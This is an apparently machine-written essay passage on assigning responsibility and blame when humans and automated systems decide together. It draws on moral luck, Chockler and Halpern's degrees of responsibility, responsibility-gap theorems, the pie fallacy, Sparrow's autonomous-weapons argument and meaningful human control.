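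Nagel thinks we are drawn both to the Control Principle and to judging people by results, and that this conflict has no satisfactory solution. He doesn't conclude that judging by results is rational. His examples also differ from the operator's position, because a revolutionary can usually decline to start a revolution, whereas the operator had to accept or reject the item, and accepting would have been wrong 92% of the time. If results alone could justify reproach, the operator would have risked it whichever button they pressed, so the standard could not have helped them choose.

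Many philosophers who reject moral luck explain our reactions differently. Usually we don't know how careful someone was, and a bad result is evidence that they were careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the epistemic argument, and a new calculation illustrates it for the example system. Suppose that half of all overrides come from careful operators, whose overrides are wrong 22% of the time, and half from operators who reject flagged items without looking, whose overrides are wrong 72% of the time. The probability that the operator was careless then rises from 50% to 77% after a loss and falls to 26% after a correct override.

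A manager who knows only that an override led to a loss is therefore right to suspect carelessness. But once the log shows that the operator examined the item and saw a reading of −1.5, the loss provides no further evidence of it. The encyclopedia describes experiments by Kneer and Machery which suggest that people often infer negligence from a bad outcome. Participants who saw only one version of a story blamed the person more when the outcome was worse, mostly because they assumed the person had been more negligent. Those who compared a harmful version with a harmless one tended to blame both people equally.

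### Responsible without being to blame

An operator who isn't to blame for a loss may still be connected with it in other ways. Bernard Williams, whose 1976 paper, together with Nagel's, began the modern debate about moral luck, imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We feel sorry for the driver and would try to console him, but we would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes it as distress about the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible.

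In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré (1998) defended a broader idea, outcome responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for what they do, including the parts they didn't intend, even when they are not to blame. For example, someone who unavoidably trips another person should apologise and help them up. Honoré argues that anyone who acts takes a chance, and that people who take credit for good results can't disown bad ones. He also thinks that accepting responsibility for both is part of having a character and a personal history.

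For Honoré, being responsible for a result mainly means owning it and trying to put it right. He treats blame separately, as depending partly on a person's capacity to choose rationally. Adams (2014) makes a similar separation in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*. He is mainly concerned with how people ought to conduct themselves given their relation to an outcome, and that relation need not make them deserve praise, blame or punishment. On either account, the operator could owe the customer an acknowledgement and the bank an explanation without having done anything wrong.

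Honoré's principle of taking the rough with the smooth is less convincing as a reason to make the operator pay. He states it for people who control a situation they may benefit from. When an analyst correctly overrides an alert, the bank keeps a satisfied customer, and probably nobody notices what the analyst did. Since the bank gets most of the benefit from good overrides, under this principle it should also bear most of the burden of bad ones. Honoré notes that the principle developed partly in the law that makes employers pay for their employees' acts.

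An operator can also deserve blame without being causally responsible for a loss. Suppose a second operator rejects a flagged item without looking at it, and the item is noise. No loss results, but the choice scores practically 0, and rejecting flagged items this way would be wrong 72% of the time. A bank that reviews decisions only after losses will question the careful operator who had the reading of −1.5 and will not find the careless one.

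## What would have happened if the human had acted differently

If the operator in the override event had accepted the item, the miss would not have happened, however careful the operator was. Many computer scientists and philosophers think a judgement about a single case should start with a counterfactual like this one.

Outcome statistics usually give only a range for the probability that a different action would have prevented a harm. A model of the event itself can give a definite answer if we know enough about how the event worked.

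### Modelling one event

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. The exogenous variables represent background conditions that the model doesn't explain. Each remaining variable has an equation that determines its value from the other variables.

In a model of the override, the background conditions are the type of item and the chance variation in what the system and the operator observed. The equations use these to determine the alert, the operator's reading and choice, and the result. The last equation gives a miss if the item is a signal and the operator rejects it.

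To find out what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently, we replace the equation for the operator's choice with "accept", keep the background conditions and the other equations the same, and recalculate. The item is still a signal, so there is no miss. The rejection was therefore pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome.

### Degrees of responsibility

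Often no single action is pivotal. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, dealt with this by asking how far each action was from being pivotal. If an action was a cause of the outcome, and N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make it pivotal, then

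degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

In a 6–5 vote, any one of the six majority voters could have changed the result by switching sides, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote, each voter's degree would be 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0, because that vote was not a cause of the victory.

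These degrees don't divide up a fixed total. The six majority voters' degrees add up to 6, and the eleven unanimous voters' degrees add up to a little under 2. Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that a degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1 but does not act like a probability.

The operator in the override has a degree of 1 for the miss. The system has a degree of 0, because its alert was correct and the operator would have rejected an item with a reading of −1.5 even without an alert.

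The same is true of every mistake this operator makes, because whenever one of the two actions is wrong, the other is right. The operator's degree of responsibility is 1 for each of the roughly 94 wrong decisions in every 1,000, no matter how carefully the operator made it.

A person can also have a degree of 1 when the average human share is 0. An ideal worker in the Israeli cheese factory had a share of 0. But a worker who pressed the button after a false alert had a degree of 1, because not pressing it would have saved the milk. The faulty sensor also had a degree of 1, because the worker would not have started the cleaning without the alert.

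### Blame as an expectation

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what the person believed before acting. It is the expected degree of responsibility. To calculate it, we find the degree of responsibility the action would have in each situation the person considered possible, multiply it by the probability the person gave to that situation, and add up the results.

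They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After they all shoot, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

In the override, an ideal operator thought there was an 8% chance that the item was a signal. Rejecting the item would cause a miss if, and only if, it was a signal, so the operator's degree of blame for the miss is 8%. This figure would be the same if the item had turned out to be noise.

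The next table compares this operator with one who rejected a flagged item without looking at it and also missed a signal. The blame figures are new calculations.

| Measure | Question it answers | Careful operator | Operator who didn't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information share | How far did the operator's own evidence shape the probability estimate? | 79% | 0% |
| Reasonableness score | How close was the choice to the best one, given the operator's evidence? | 1 | practically 0 |
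| Degree of responsibility | How close was the choice to being pivotal? | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame | How likely was the choice to cause a miss, as far as the operator could tell? | 8% | 72% |

Of the four measures, only the degree of responsibility is the same for both operators. An investigator can use it to establish that the outcome depended on an operator's choice, but needs one of the other measures, or a different kind of evidence, to judge how well the operator chose.

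Chockler and Halpern recognise that a court may care less about what people believed than about what they should have believed. In their example, a patient with high blood pressure dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had no idea that the drug could be dangerous, their degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. A doctor who knew about both the danger and the patient's high blood pressure would have a high degree of blame.

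That correction can also help a careless person. Suppose the operator who didn't look would have seen a reading of −1.5. If we judge the operator by what he or she should have known, the blame falls from 72% to 8%, so the operator benefits from evidence he or she never collected. The calculation does not count the failure to look, which is a separate fault.

### How we describe the outcome

Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and the merits of the alternatives. The 8% is the chance that rejecting the item would cause a miss, and the calculation leaves out the 92% chance that accepting it would have caused a false alarm. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, considers the alternatives. He defines someone as morally responsible for an outcome if their action caused it and they believed they could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. (He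 also requires control over the action, but assumes it throughout.) The belief condition holds if the person thought another action would have made the outcome less likely.

This test gives two answers for the override, because the same event can be correctly described as "a miss" or "a wrong decision". If the outcome is described as a miss, the operator is responsible, because accepting the item would have reduced the chance of a miss from 8% to 0. The operator is not responsible if it is described as a wrong decision, because accepting would have raised the chance of a wrong decision from 8% to 92%.

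Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, and leaves the downsides of the alternatives to a later theory of blame. So he could accept that the operator is responsible for the miss and deny that this is a criticism. But an investigator who writes "responsible for the missed fraud" in a report should know that this finding depends largely on how the outcome is described. Describing it as "a wrong decision" seems fairer when judging an operator who had to choose between two risks.

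### When several actions were each enough

Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, call the "but for" test both too inclusive and too strict. A person's birth passes the test for everything they do in their fifties, while no action passes if several were each enough to produce the outcome.

Suppose a bank releases a transfer if either of two analysts approves it, and both approve a fraudulent one. The transfer would have gone through even if one of them had refused, so under the "but for" test neither analyst caused the loss. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each analyst a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each approval would have decided the outcome if the other analyst had refused. If the bank had required both approvals, either analyst could have stopped the transfer, and each would have a degree of 1.

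The formula therefore avoids the absurd result that nobody contributed, but it lets the bank lower each analyst's degree of responsibility by adding more analysts. If ten analysts can each release a transfer and all approve it, each has a degree of 1/10, although each did exactly what they would have done alone.

Under another test, common in legal theory, an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Hiller and Heitzig imagine five people pushing a car off a cliff when three would have been enough. Any three of them form a sufficient set, and removing any member would make that set insufficient. Each of the five belongs to such a set, so all five are causes. This test gives only a yes or a no, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

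Beckers uses a stricter version of the NESS test, which also requires that some alternative action would not have produced the outcome by the same route. He applies it to two assassins whose bullets hit the victim's heart at the same moment, and both count as causes. If each was certain that the other would shoot, neither believed that holding fire would make the death less likely, so a definition based only on the probability of the death would hold neither responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable, so he also counts people as responsible if they could have made themselves less likely to cause the outcome without making the outcome more likely, and failed to do so.

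The order of these two conditions matters. In another of Beckers's examples, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. The assassin can make the explosion certain by turning on his own switch. If he leaves it off and the colleague goes ahead, an extra detonator activates, so leaving it off would also count as a cause. Turning the switch on therefore gives him a 40% chance of causing the explosion, and leaving it off gives him a 60% chance. If only avoiding being a cause mattered, he ought to turn it on. Beckers's rule puts the probability of the explosion first, so the assassin is responsible if he turns it on.

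Hiller and Heitzig prefer to measure how much an action raised the objective probability of the outcome, and they generally don't allow assumptions about how likely other people are to act. Otherwise, they argue, any soldier in a firing squad could escape responsibility by pointing out that the others would almost certainly have shot. An analyst who approves a suspicious transfer could make the same excuse by saying that "someone else would have let it through anyway". Beckers's second condition and Hiller and Heitzig's restriction both rule out this excuse.

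### Choosing what to compare with

The operator in the override had only one alternative, but people in most workplaces have several. We could also compare the event with a different arrangement of people and machines. Qi and colleagues do this by comparing a system in which a person decides everything with one in which an AI flags only uncertain cases for the person.

They first measure the overall blameworthiness of using the AI as the amount by which its use raises the probability of a bad outcome, or zero if it doesn't. They can reduce this amount to account for cost savings. The result is an average over many cases and applies to the decision to introduce the system.

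One way to assign responsibility for a single error is to check whether it would also have happened if the person had decided alone. The error is inevitable if so and avoidable if not. Under this approach, the human is responsible only for inevitable errors that the AI flagged, and the AI and the designer of the flagging rule are responsible for the rest.

Qi and colleagues tried this on pneumonia detection, using a set of 5,863 chest X-rays. A weak image-recognition model served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the proportion of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the proportion of pneumonia cases found. The combined system scored 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the "doctor" alone. They treat this drop as the system's overall blameworthiness.

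| Type of error | Number | Responsible under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | AI and designer of the flagging rule |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | AI and designer of the flagging rule |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | Human |

Because a program played the doctor, the researchers could run it on every scan and see what it would have decided. A hospital can't do that with a real doctor. It could ask other doctors to read the unflagged scans without telling them the outcome, but this would only show what those doctors would have done.

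The rule for flagged errors is doubtful, even though it covers only two cases here. Qi and colleagues justify it by saying that human ability limits what the system can achieve. But if a doctor reads flagged scans the same way with or without the AI, every error on them is inevitable by their definition. The doctor is then held responsible for all of these errors, whether the scan was unreadable or the doctor was not paying attention.

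Whether the error was "inevitable" also depends on what the doctor's choice is compared with. A different diagnosis would have been correct, so the doctor's choice was pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. The error was inevitable only in the sense that this doctor would also have made it working alone. The rule makes sense for assigning role responsibility, since somebody should have to explain the diagnosis, but assigning blame requires a further test, such as whether a competent doctor would have read the scan correctly.

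The rule has no category for cases where the AI misleads a doctor into an error the doctor wouldn't have made alone. Such an error would be avoidable, but the doctor would still have made the final decision.

#### Narrowing someone's safe options

In traffic, there is no obvious "other action" to compare with, because everyone on the road is always doing something. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, therefore compare what a road user did with an expected move, which they call the *move de rigueur*. They score how far the actual move narrowed another person's safe options:

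score = (safe options after the expected move − safe options after the actual move) / safe options after the expected move

The options are the ways the other person could accelerate, brake or turn over a short period, and an option is safe if it doesn't lead to a collision.

In the main example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. The robot's turn removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options compared with keeping a constant speed and direction, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian's slowing gives the robot 10% more safe options, so the pedestrian scores −0.1. A positive score means that the one who moved has some causal responsibility for the other's movement, and a negative score means the move was courteous.

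The score can be calculated without a collision, so an investigator can use it for near misses. It can also show that a first impression was wrong. In one simulated crossing, a road user who speeds up gets out of the other's way and scores −0.2, while one who slows down blocks the other's path and scores 0.1.

The result depends on which move is expected, however. George and colleagues simulated one pedestrian walking towards two others, and all three made way. They were all courteous if the norm was to hold one's course, but if the norm was to move to the left, the same movements made the first pedestrian courteous to one of the two and obstructive to the other. George and colleagues regard the design of acceptable norms as an open problem. For an operator with an alert system, one would similarly have to decide whether the expected move is to follow the alert or to use one's own judgement,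 which is a question about the job.

The score also fails when any one of several actions would have been enough to cause the outcome. If two vehicles close in on a third from both sides, and either alone would have made a collision unavoidable, each scores 0 even though together they have removed every safe option. George and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the responsibility of groups in such cases. Their score also leaves out what people knew and intended. They propose using high scores to pick out encounters for experts to examine, which seems sensible.

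### How much depends on the model

Two investigators can agree on the facts and still assign different degrees of responsibility because they use different models. Chockler and Halpern show this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's throw was also accurate and would have shattered it a moment later.

In a simple model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A more detailed model also records whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's throw is then no longer a cause and has a degree of 0. Suzy's throw has a degree of 1, because we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, in which case the bottle would not have broken without her throw. But this requires us to imagine that Suzy didn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still missed. If we rule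 that out as unreasonable, Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2.

The bank's two analysts could be in the same position. If the first approval releases the money and the second arrives a minute later, a model that ignores timing assigns each analyst a responsibility of 1/2, while a model that includes it assigns the second analyst 0. The more detailed model is clearly better here. But whether the first analyst gets 1/2 or 1 still depends on which imaginary situations the investigator allows, and the investigator can't settle that from the log.

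The problem is harder when decisions are made in sequence, because changing one may change what everybody does next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies situations in which several agents act repeatedly and each sees only part of what is going on.

In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin who is watching poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there. The man survives. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, which later versions of the degree of responsibility rely on, counts the antidote as a cause of his survival because he would have died if he had drunk the poison without it. But without the antidote, there would have been no poison. Halpern suggested excluding abnormal situations from the comparison, but Triantafyllou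 and colleagues found other sequences in which the definition gives the wrong answer even with this change. They propose a new definition that accounts for how each agent's decisions depend on what it has seen so far.

To measure the effect of such problems, they simulated the card game Goofspiel and calculated the players' degrees of responsibility before and after correcting for them. The maximum total change in those degrees ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method. They also designed methods that prevent agents from lowering their own degree of responsibility by increasing how many of their own actions would have to change to avoid the outcome.

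When outcomes depend partly on chance, causal models have the same weakness as outcome statistics, because several models can fit all the probabilities and still give different answers about one instance. Triantafyllou and colleagues chose a class of models that excludes some implausible answers, but that choice is an assumption that any investigator who made it would have to defend.

### Decisions for which nobody is responsible

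Counterfactual definitions can also help people design a decision procedure that ensures somebody will be responsible for the result. Naumov and Tao hold a person responsible for an outcome if that person at some point had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everybody else did.

One of their examples is the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the president can authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, since each could have prevented the launch. If the president gives the order and one officer doesn't turn their key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch alone.

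Naumov and Tao prove that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure leaves no responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however the process unfolds, one person at some point has the power to guarantee either answer. The person need not use this power. A university dean who may either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three is a dictator in this sense, and remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

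An operator with the last word is such a dictator over accepting and rejecting, but doesn't know whether the item is a signal. If Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one, Bob could have picked the other, but Naumov and Tao think it would be wrong to blame him because he didn't know which was which. They therefore also require that the person knew how to prevent the outcome. By this definition, the operator in the override is responsible for rejecting the item but not for missing a signal, although Chockler and Halpern's formula gives a degree of responsibility of 1 for the miss.

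The theorem's limits make it less discouraging for anyone who wants to share decisions. It fails if there is a third possible result, because one person may then be able to rule out any particular result without being able to guarantee one. It also requires a responsible person for every result, good or bad. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, require one only for bad results, and find many procedures with no gap and no dictator. If only a launch requires a responsible person, the missile rule has no gap. Similarly, a bank that worries only about releasing fraudulent transfers can give two analysts a veto each. Both will be responsible for any fraud they let through, but each can blame the other.

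A person can be responsible in this sense without being at fault. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. The lorry driver couldn't have stopped in time, but the uncle could have avoided the crash by driving on. In Jiang and Naumov's analysis, the uncle is the only person responsible, although he was trying to obey the law.

### Responsibility for a gap

Letting people decide in turn, knowing the earlier decisions, closes some responsibility gaps but not all. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor isn't responsible for the execution because he or she can't overrule the board, and the board isn't responsible because the governor might have refused anyway. The same problem arises if the governor decides first.

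In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) propose to remedy the gap by asking who could have prevented it. They call this second-order responsibility. If the board had supported clemency, the decision would have passed to the governor, who would then have been responsible for any execution. The board is therefore second-order responsible when it refuses. Similarly, if a conference paper goes unreviewed because the chair never assigned it to anyone, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap.

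There can be a gap at the second level too, for example if the chair falls ill and nobody has appointed a replacement. We can then ask about a third level. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n people each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier choices, and some combination of choices would have avoided the harm, then somebody is responsible at level n or below.

Second-order responsibility has an advantage over holding a group responsible. Suppose three factories decide in turn whether to dump waste in a river, and one load is enough to kill the fish. The first factory doesn't dump and the other two do. The smallest group that could have saved the fish consists of the second and third factories, which can blame each other. Second-order responsibility falls on the second factory alone, because if it had not dumped, the third would have been plainly responsible for any harm.

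This verdict is less clearly right for the third factory, which also dumped its waste and escapes individual responsibility only because the fish would have died anyway. The method is more convincing for organisations, where one person's job is to make sure that another is in a position to decide. If a bank's alerts go to a queue that no analyst has been told to watch, no analyst could have been expected to stop a fraud, and the manager who left the queue unassigned is the person to question. Checking a procedure for such gaps is computationally very hard in general, and gets harder with each added level, but for a handful of people one can check every combination of choices.

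## Whether responsibility is a share at all

Two of the measures described so far, the average human share and the information share, divide a fixed total between the person and the machine. If responsibility worked the same way, every improvement in the machine would leave the person less responsible.

Many philosophers deny that responsibility is a share. In 1985, Michael Zimmerman objected to the idea that an outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, which is divided like a pie so that each person gets less when more people are responsible. Philosophers who agree with him call this idea the pie fallacy. They hold that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between the two, and not on how responsible anyone else is.

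### Two people who are each fully responsible

The usual argument starts with an assassin who shoots and kills someone. In a second version, another assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been deadly. The first assassin does the same thing with the same intention in both versions, and his bullet is enough to kill in both, so the other man's shot does not seem to make him any less responsible. Both assassins seem fully responsible for one death, which would be impossible if they had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

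In a third version, the victim is so hardy that only two bullets together can kill him. Zimmerman thinks the first assassin is still just as responsible, because whether any shot kills depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest. Some philosophers who also reject the idea that responsibility is divided like a pie disagree. They count the second bullet as a cause and the missing vest as a background condition, so the first shot only contributed to the death and the first assassin is somewhat less responsible. But he would be less responsible by the same amount if the second gun had gone off by accident with nobody holding it, so the other assassin hasn't taken any responsibility away from him.

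The bank that needs its analysts' approval to release a transfer can be in either position. The table compares these views with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, for two analysts who both approve a fraudulent transfer.

| Bank's rule | Chockler and Halpern's degree for each analyst | Critics of the pie |
|---|---|---|
| Either approval is enough | 1/2 | Each is fully responsible |
| Both approvals are necessary | 1 | Each is fully responsible (Zimmerman) or partly responsible (others) |

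Some critics accuse Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy, which is only partly fair because their degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total. But their formula does give each analyst a lower degree when a colleague's approval would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern defend this by saying that responsibility is more diffuse in a larger majority. People also feel that responsibility is more diffuse in a 100–99 vote than in a 1–0 vote, although the formula gives every winning voter a degree of 1 in both. So the feeling may be a reaction to the number of people involved, which the critics think is irrelevant.

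The critics seem right about the first row when it comes to judging the two analysts. Each saw a suspicious transfer and did everything necessary to release it.

The same reasoning applies when the other contributor is a machine. Suppose the alert in the override event had come from a better system, with a d' of 3.0 instead of 2.0. The operator sees the same reading of −1.5 and rejects the item, which is still the better choice. A new calculation puts the operator's information share at 69%, down from 79%, though the operator has done nothing differently.

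The better system's alerts are more reliable. The chance that the flagged item is a signal is now 18% instead of 8%, so the operator takes a bigger risk by overriding the alert. Someone who read the information share as a share of blame would conclude that the operator had become less blameworthy, even though overriding the alert had become harder to justify. Douer and Meyer present the information share only as a measure of causal responsibility, and this example is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of blame.

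### How a machine can still reduce a person's responsibility

Critics of the idea that responsibility is divided into shares can accept that machines affect how responsible a person is. On one version of their view, a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on how much their action contributed to it, how much control they had over the action, and how well they could foresee the outcome. A machine can affect all three. An operator whose override button is disconnected has no control, and an operator who has never learned the system's error rates may be unable to foresee a loss. Both have an excuse, and it would be just as good if no other person or machine were responsible for anything.

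Philosophers test whether responsibility is a share by imagining a man who plants a bomb outside an enemy's house and lights the fuse. The fuse fizzles out, but another of the victim's enemies happens to walk past and relights it, and the bomb kills the victim. The first man seems less responsible than if his own flame had reached the bomb. He would seem less responsible in the same way if lightning had relit the fuse. Lightning can't take over responsibility, so his responsibility can seem smaller even when nobody has taken over part of it.

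Someone who puts another person in a difficult position can be fully responsible for the result while that person is responsible too, although people sometimes speak of responsibility "shifting" to the first. Suppose a villain sends a runaway trolley towards ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it to a track where it will kill one person, the villain's intended victim. The villain is fully responsible for that death. The bystander is also responsible because he chose to divert the trolley, though he may deserve praise for saving ten lives. He would not be responsible if the villain had hypnotised him into pulling the lever, because he would not have been acting for any reason of his own. Similarly, a company that gives an analyst a badly designed job may be fully responsible for a loss, and the analyst may be responsible too, depending on how much choice the job left.

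This objection to shares doesn't give an investigator a way to combine contribution, control and foresight into one judgement. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Vallentyne (2010) says that philosophers have explored responsibility for outcomes very little, and that partial responsibility in particular needs more work.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

If several people can be fully responsible for one harm, it may also be possible for nobody to be. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives the best-known argument that nobody would be responsible for harm done by weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and makes no targeting error. A human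 pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

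Sparrow argues that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer for its choices. The officer looks like a better candidate because armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but shells don't choose their targets.

Sparrow thinks we can't blame the machine either. In his view, punishment makes sense only for someone who can suffer, and whose suffering would be a serious wrong if they were innocent. He doesn't believe machines will ever meet this condition. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but don't understand enough to be morally responsible.

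Sparrow thinks this matters because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that if we kill people and no one accepts responsibility, we "treat our enemy like vermin", and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who made the decision and why. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to their potential victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

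Sparrow says that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he expects the speed of combat to eventually rule this out. He also sees a version of the problem when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have to rely on an AI that interprets the radar data and marks each object on the screen as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it isn't clear that we can hold the pilot responsible for shooting. This pilot is in much the same position as an operator with an alert system.

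Part of Sparrow's argument comes close to the pie fallacy. He writes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. In a note, he calls this an oversimplification and allows that others can share some responsibility. If two assassins can each be fully responsible, an officer's responsibility doesn't have to shrink as the weapon's autonomy grows.

The rest of the argument is about the officer's own lack of control, and someone who denies that responsibility is divided into shares can accept it. Its weakness is that we blame officers for where unpredictable shells land, so Sparrow needs to explain how a weapon that chooses its target differs from one that is merely unpredictable. He says smart weapons should be more reliable than dumb ones, so their autonomy can't just be unpredictability. In his view, they "could" attack other targets in some further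 sense, which he admits must remain "somewhat mysterious".

### Four gaps, and which of them a number could help to close

Sparrow is mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the lack of anyone to blame as one of four problems, which have different causes and need different remedies.

When an automated car crashes, the driver, the manufacturer, two or three software companies, the agencies that set standards and the many other drivers whose data trained the system may all have contributed. Each may have a legitimate excuse, because none could reasonably have predicted or prevented the crash. Some writers call this the culpability gap. Large organisations had this problem long before AI, and ethicists call it the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25,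 a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person.

The moral accountability gap is a loss of the ability to explain oneself to others. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. This is a problem even if no harm occurs and the patient doesn't want to blame anyone.

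The public accountability gap concerns the explanations officials owe citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems have moved discretion from case officers, who used to meet the public, to programmers and data analysts who never do. Some US states allocated welfare benefits using software from private contractors, who were unable or unwilling to explain the software's mistakes.

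The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that preventing bad effects of its products is somebody else's job. A soldier may know the law of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not discuss numerical measures. The last column of the table is an inference from what measures such as Douer and Meyer's can show.

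| Gap | What is missing | What a number could add |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Evidence of what one person knew and how well they chose |
| Moral accountability | Reasons that people can give each other | Very little |
| Public accountability | An official explanation to citizens | A check on claims that officials make the decisions |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and can fulfil them | A warning before deployment that the human will change almost nothing |

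The average human share is probably most useful for active responsibility, because designers can calculate it while they can still change the operator's role. It could also help with public accountability. If a benefits office says its staff decide every claim, it could publish the average human share of those decisions. Citizens would then know whether to question the staff or the people who set up the software, but the figure would not give them an explanation.

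A number may only confirm the culpability gap. If everyone involved in a loss has a reasonableness score of 1, we know more exactly that nobody chose badly, but there is still nobody to blame. As for moral accountability, a patient who asks why she received a diagnosis learns nothing useful from hearing that the doctor's information share was 30%.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think most existing proposals deal with only one of the gaps. Explainable AI may help the doctor, but an explanation that a few experts can produce months later won't help a driver prevent a crash. A compensation fund pays victims without giving anyone a stronger motive to be careful. Their own proposal relies on a theory of "meaningful human control" that Santoni de Sio had developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. The phrase means something quite different here than it does for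 Douer and Meyer, who proposed the human share as a measure of such control. The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system of people, machines and organisations to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. It failed the tracking condition even when its answers were right, because they depended on something that none of its users cared about.

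A system can meet the tracking condition without anyone supervising it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic. The average human share in that car's decisions would be 0%, yet the car could be under meaningful human control. An operator who decides by flipping a coin has a share of 100% but fails the condition completely.

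Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use understands what the system can and can't do. That person must also be aware that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does, and must be able to act accordingly. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible because they chose earlier to drink and then drive. Likewise, a doctor who skips mandatory training on a drug's dangers can't excuse a later mistake by saying she didn't know about them.

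#### Choices that single-event measures leave out

Tracing can lead to people who were not present at the event. Suppose a manager removes the operator of the example system to save money, knowing that this will cause about 21 extra mistakes per 1,000 items. When one of those mistakes causes a loss, Douer and Meyer's method sets the human contribution to zero because the system acted alone. Tracing leads to the manager, who understood the system and chose to use it without an operator.

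Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the same approach to the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The legal process concentrated on the operator in the car, who could have intervened and didn't. But Uber had decided to test features on a public road before they were safe, and the state's authorities had allowed this to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair to attribute some moral culpability, at least at first sight, to both Uber and the authorities, and to expect both to explain their choices to the victim's relatives and the public.

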